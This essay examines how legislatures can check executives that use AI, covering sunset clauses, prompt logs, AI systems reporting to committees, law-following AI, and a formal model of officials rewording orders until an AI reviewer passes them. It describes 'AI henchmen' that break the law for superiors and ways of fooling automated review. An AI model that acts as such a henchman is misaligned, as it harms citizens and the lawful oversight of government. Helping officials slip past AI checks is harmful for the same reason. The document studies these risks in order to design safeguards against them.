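Sunset clauses make a law or power expire on a set date, so the executive must return to the legislature to renew it. From 1689, Parliament let the Crown discipline its army under Mutiny Acts that lasted only about a year, which was one reason the Crown had to keep calling Parliament. When a sunset clause covers a power to make decrees, as in Venezuela, the decrees should also lapse unless the legislature confirms them. Otherwise a government could use AI to write hundreds of decrees before the deadline,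 and they would stay in force after it.

Legislators should be careful about which laws they put an end date on, because a sunset clause strengthens them when it applies to a power the government wants but weakens them when it applies to a programme they want to keep. In the spending example, the deciding member would accept far more than she wanted if the fallback were zero, as it is when a programme expires. A loyal majority can also renew any expiring law, as the Reichstag did with the Enabling Act.

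### Access to prompts, logs and assumptions

Human officials write memos and remember what they did, and some of them talk to legislators. To replace part of that evidence when AI does the work, Forethought proposes keeping complete logs of government AI use as federal records. Government contracts with AI companies often forbid the companies to keep data, so legislators can't count on getting the evidence from a vendor later. Peterson cites Britain's standard for recording the algorithms its government uses and the Netherlands' public register. A register of systems can show that a ministry uses a drafting tool, but not what an official asked it to write.

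Prompt logs can also mislead, since a minister can decide something over the phone and then have an aide type a respectable prompt for the record. The assumptions and data behind a forecast are harder to fake because rival analysts can rerun it and check the result. If a legislature can get only one kind of access, it should ask for the assumptions and data.

Legislators in some countries have a good opportunity to demand such safeguards. Forethought points out, for example, that the US Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and that members can attach conditions to them more easily than they can pass a separate law. Because the executive needs those bills, attaching conditions is a form of ordinary legislative bargaining. This approach works much better for the armed forces and intelligence agencies than for a transport regulator.

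### Systems that report to committees or refuse orders

AI systems in the executive branch could also inform the legislature directly. In a research agenda published in Lawfare, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether these systems could send live updates to committees, report abuses to Congress or comply with subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) automatically. This would make up for some of the leaks lost when a scheme needs three officials instead of a hundred.

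The executive would run the system, though, and could change what it reports. A committee might also receive too many flagged decisions to review. If a system made a million decisions a year and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the committee would get 1,000 false alarms a year. A committee led by the president's party might not investigate the valid alarms.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that government AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their superiors tell them to. Lawfare contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would loyally break the law whenever that helped their superiors. A human official may refuse an illegal order partly out of fear of punishment, which software doesn't feel.

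*Law-Following AI* gives the example of a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by secretly stopping his medicine, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, but that law applies only to a "person", so he couldn't use it against an AI warden and might have no one else to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore keep AI agents out of certain government jobs unless somebody had shown that they reliably follow the law. They prefer this to banning AI agents from government altogether, because a ban would give up real benefits and rival states might not follow it.

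According to the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, the law is a better standard than general ethics for what an AI agent should refuse to do, because it comes from a short list of recognised sources and has procedures for settling disputes. But somebody has to interpret the law before a court does. A February 2025 executive order makes the president's and attorney general's interpretations authoritative for the US executive branch. A model that followed their interpretations would refuse very little that they wanted. It is still unsettled which laws an agent should follow and how sure it must be that an action is illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the legal basis and technical feasibility of law-following AI.

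An AI system that follows the law would have refused Yoon Suk Yeol's order to drag members out of South Korea's National Assembly, if it judged the order illegal. But it would have carried out the decrees that Hitler's cabinet made under the Enabling Act, because the Reichstag had given the cabinet the power to make law. So this safeguard protects legislators from an executive that breaks the law, but not from their own decision to give the executive unlimited power.

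### When the next government inherits the system

A later government can learn to get around almost every safeguard that uses records and automatic checks. In April 2026, Peterson set out a formal model of how this risk grows.

Suppose an agency's AI reviewer either passes a proposed order or flags it. An official who wants to harm the president's opponents can rewrite an order until it passes. If each version has a 1% chance of passing and still doing lasting damage, the official has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and more than a 99% chance within 500.

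Peterson gives the chance that this quiet kind of abuse succeeds as 1 − e^(−(μ₀ + ηxs)), where x is the share of official decisions that go through AI review and s is how standardised the review is, from 0 to 1. The term μ₀ covers the risk that exists without such a system, and η measures how much insiders can gain from learning its rules. Standardisation makes this abuse more likely to succeed, but it also makes open lawbreaking easier to catch. The table uses made-up figures, with μ₀ at 0.1 and x at 0.8, and assumes that an authoritarian leader has already taken office.

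| How standardised the review is | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds (η = 1) | Either succeeds (η = 1) | Either succeeds (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 60% | 10% | 64% | 64% |
| Halfway | 20% | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Fully | 10% | 59% | 63% | 45% |

When η is 1, standardising the review halfway makes the country safer, but standardising it fully removes nearly all of that benefit. Peterson doesn't estimate the model from data, so we can't use it to tell where a real agency would fall in such a table. Clearer rules might also settle doubtful legal questions and leave officials less to exploit. Peterson accepts that more standardisation would stop being dangerous if this happened fast enough.

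The last column shows why η matters. Governments can reduce η by limiting how many versions of an order an official may submit, by separating the people who review orders from those who carry them out, and by letting courts or overseers reverse bad decisions quickly. Logs should therefore go to legislators and auditors, while a minister's staff should have limited access to the checking system. A law-following AI that explains each refusal in detail is easier for a court to assess, but its explanations also show a dishonest official how to reword the order.

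These protections need laws and independent staff, so they are usually introduced after the AI. Peterson argues that a budget crisis can push a government to automate quickly, and that later governments will probably undo only part of the automation because rebuilding the system costs too much. Legislators have more influence if they set conditions before funding the expansion.

### How much delay is worth keeping

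Delay does some harm even when it prevents abuse. Suppose a safety rule would save 100 lives a year, so a 60-day review would lead to about 16 deaths that the rule would have prevented. Suppose also that one rule in ten has a flaw that halves its benefit, and that the review would catch it. The review would then save 25 lives on average if the agency would otherwise take five years to correct the flaw, but only five if the agency could correct it within a year, so it would be worth the delay only in the first case. Long reviews make most sense for measures that are hard to undo, such as changes to election rules, courts or the legislature's own powers.

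Much of the delay in government doesn't help anyone bargain. For example, the US Transportation Department spent months finishing its rule on rulemaking after comments had closed, and nobody outside the department could use that time to object. AI could shorten this kind of delay without cutting the time people have to read and respond to proposals. Forethought favours safeguards that don't much reduce what governments can do with AI, since a democracy also has to survive competition from other states.

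Emergencies are harder, because a government may have to act before anyone can review its decision. Brazil has a sensible compromise, in which a provisional measure takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. Before 2001, presidents could keep reissuing measures that Congress hadn't voted on, and some stayed in force for years. A 2001 constitutional amendment barred them from reissuing a lapsed or rejected measure in the same legislative session. A government with AI could reword a lapsed measure in minutes and call it new, so the rule needs a court or legislature willing to treat a reworded measure as the same one if it does the same thing.
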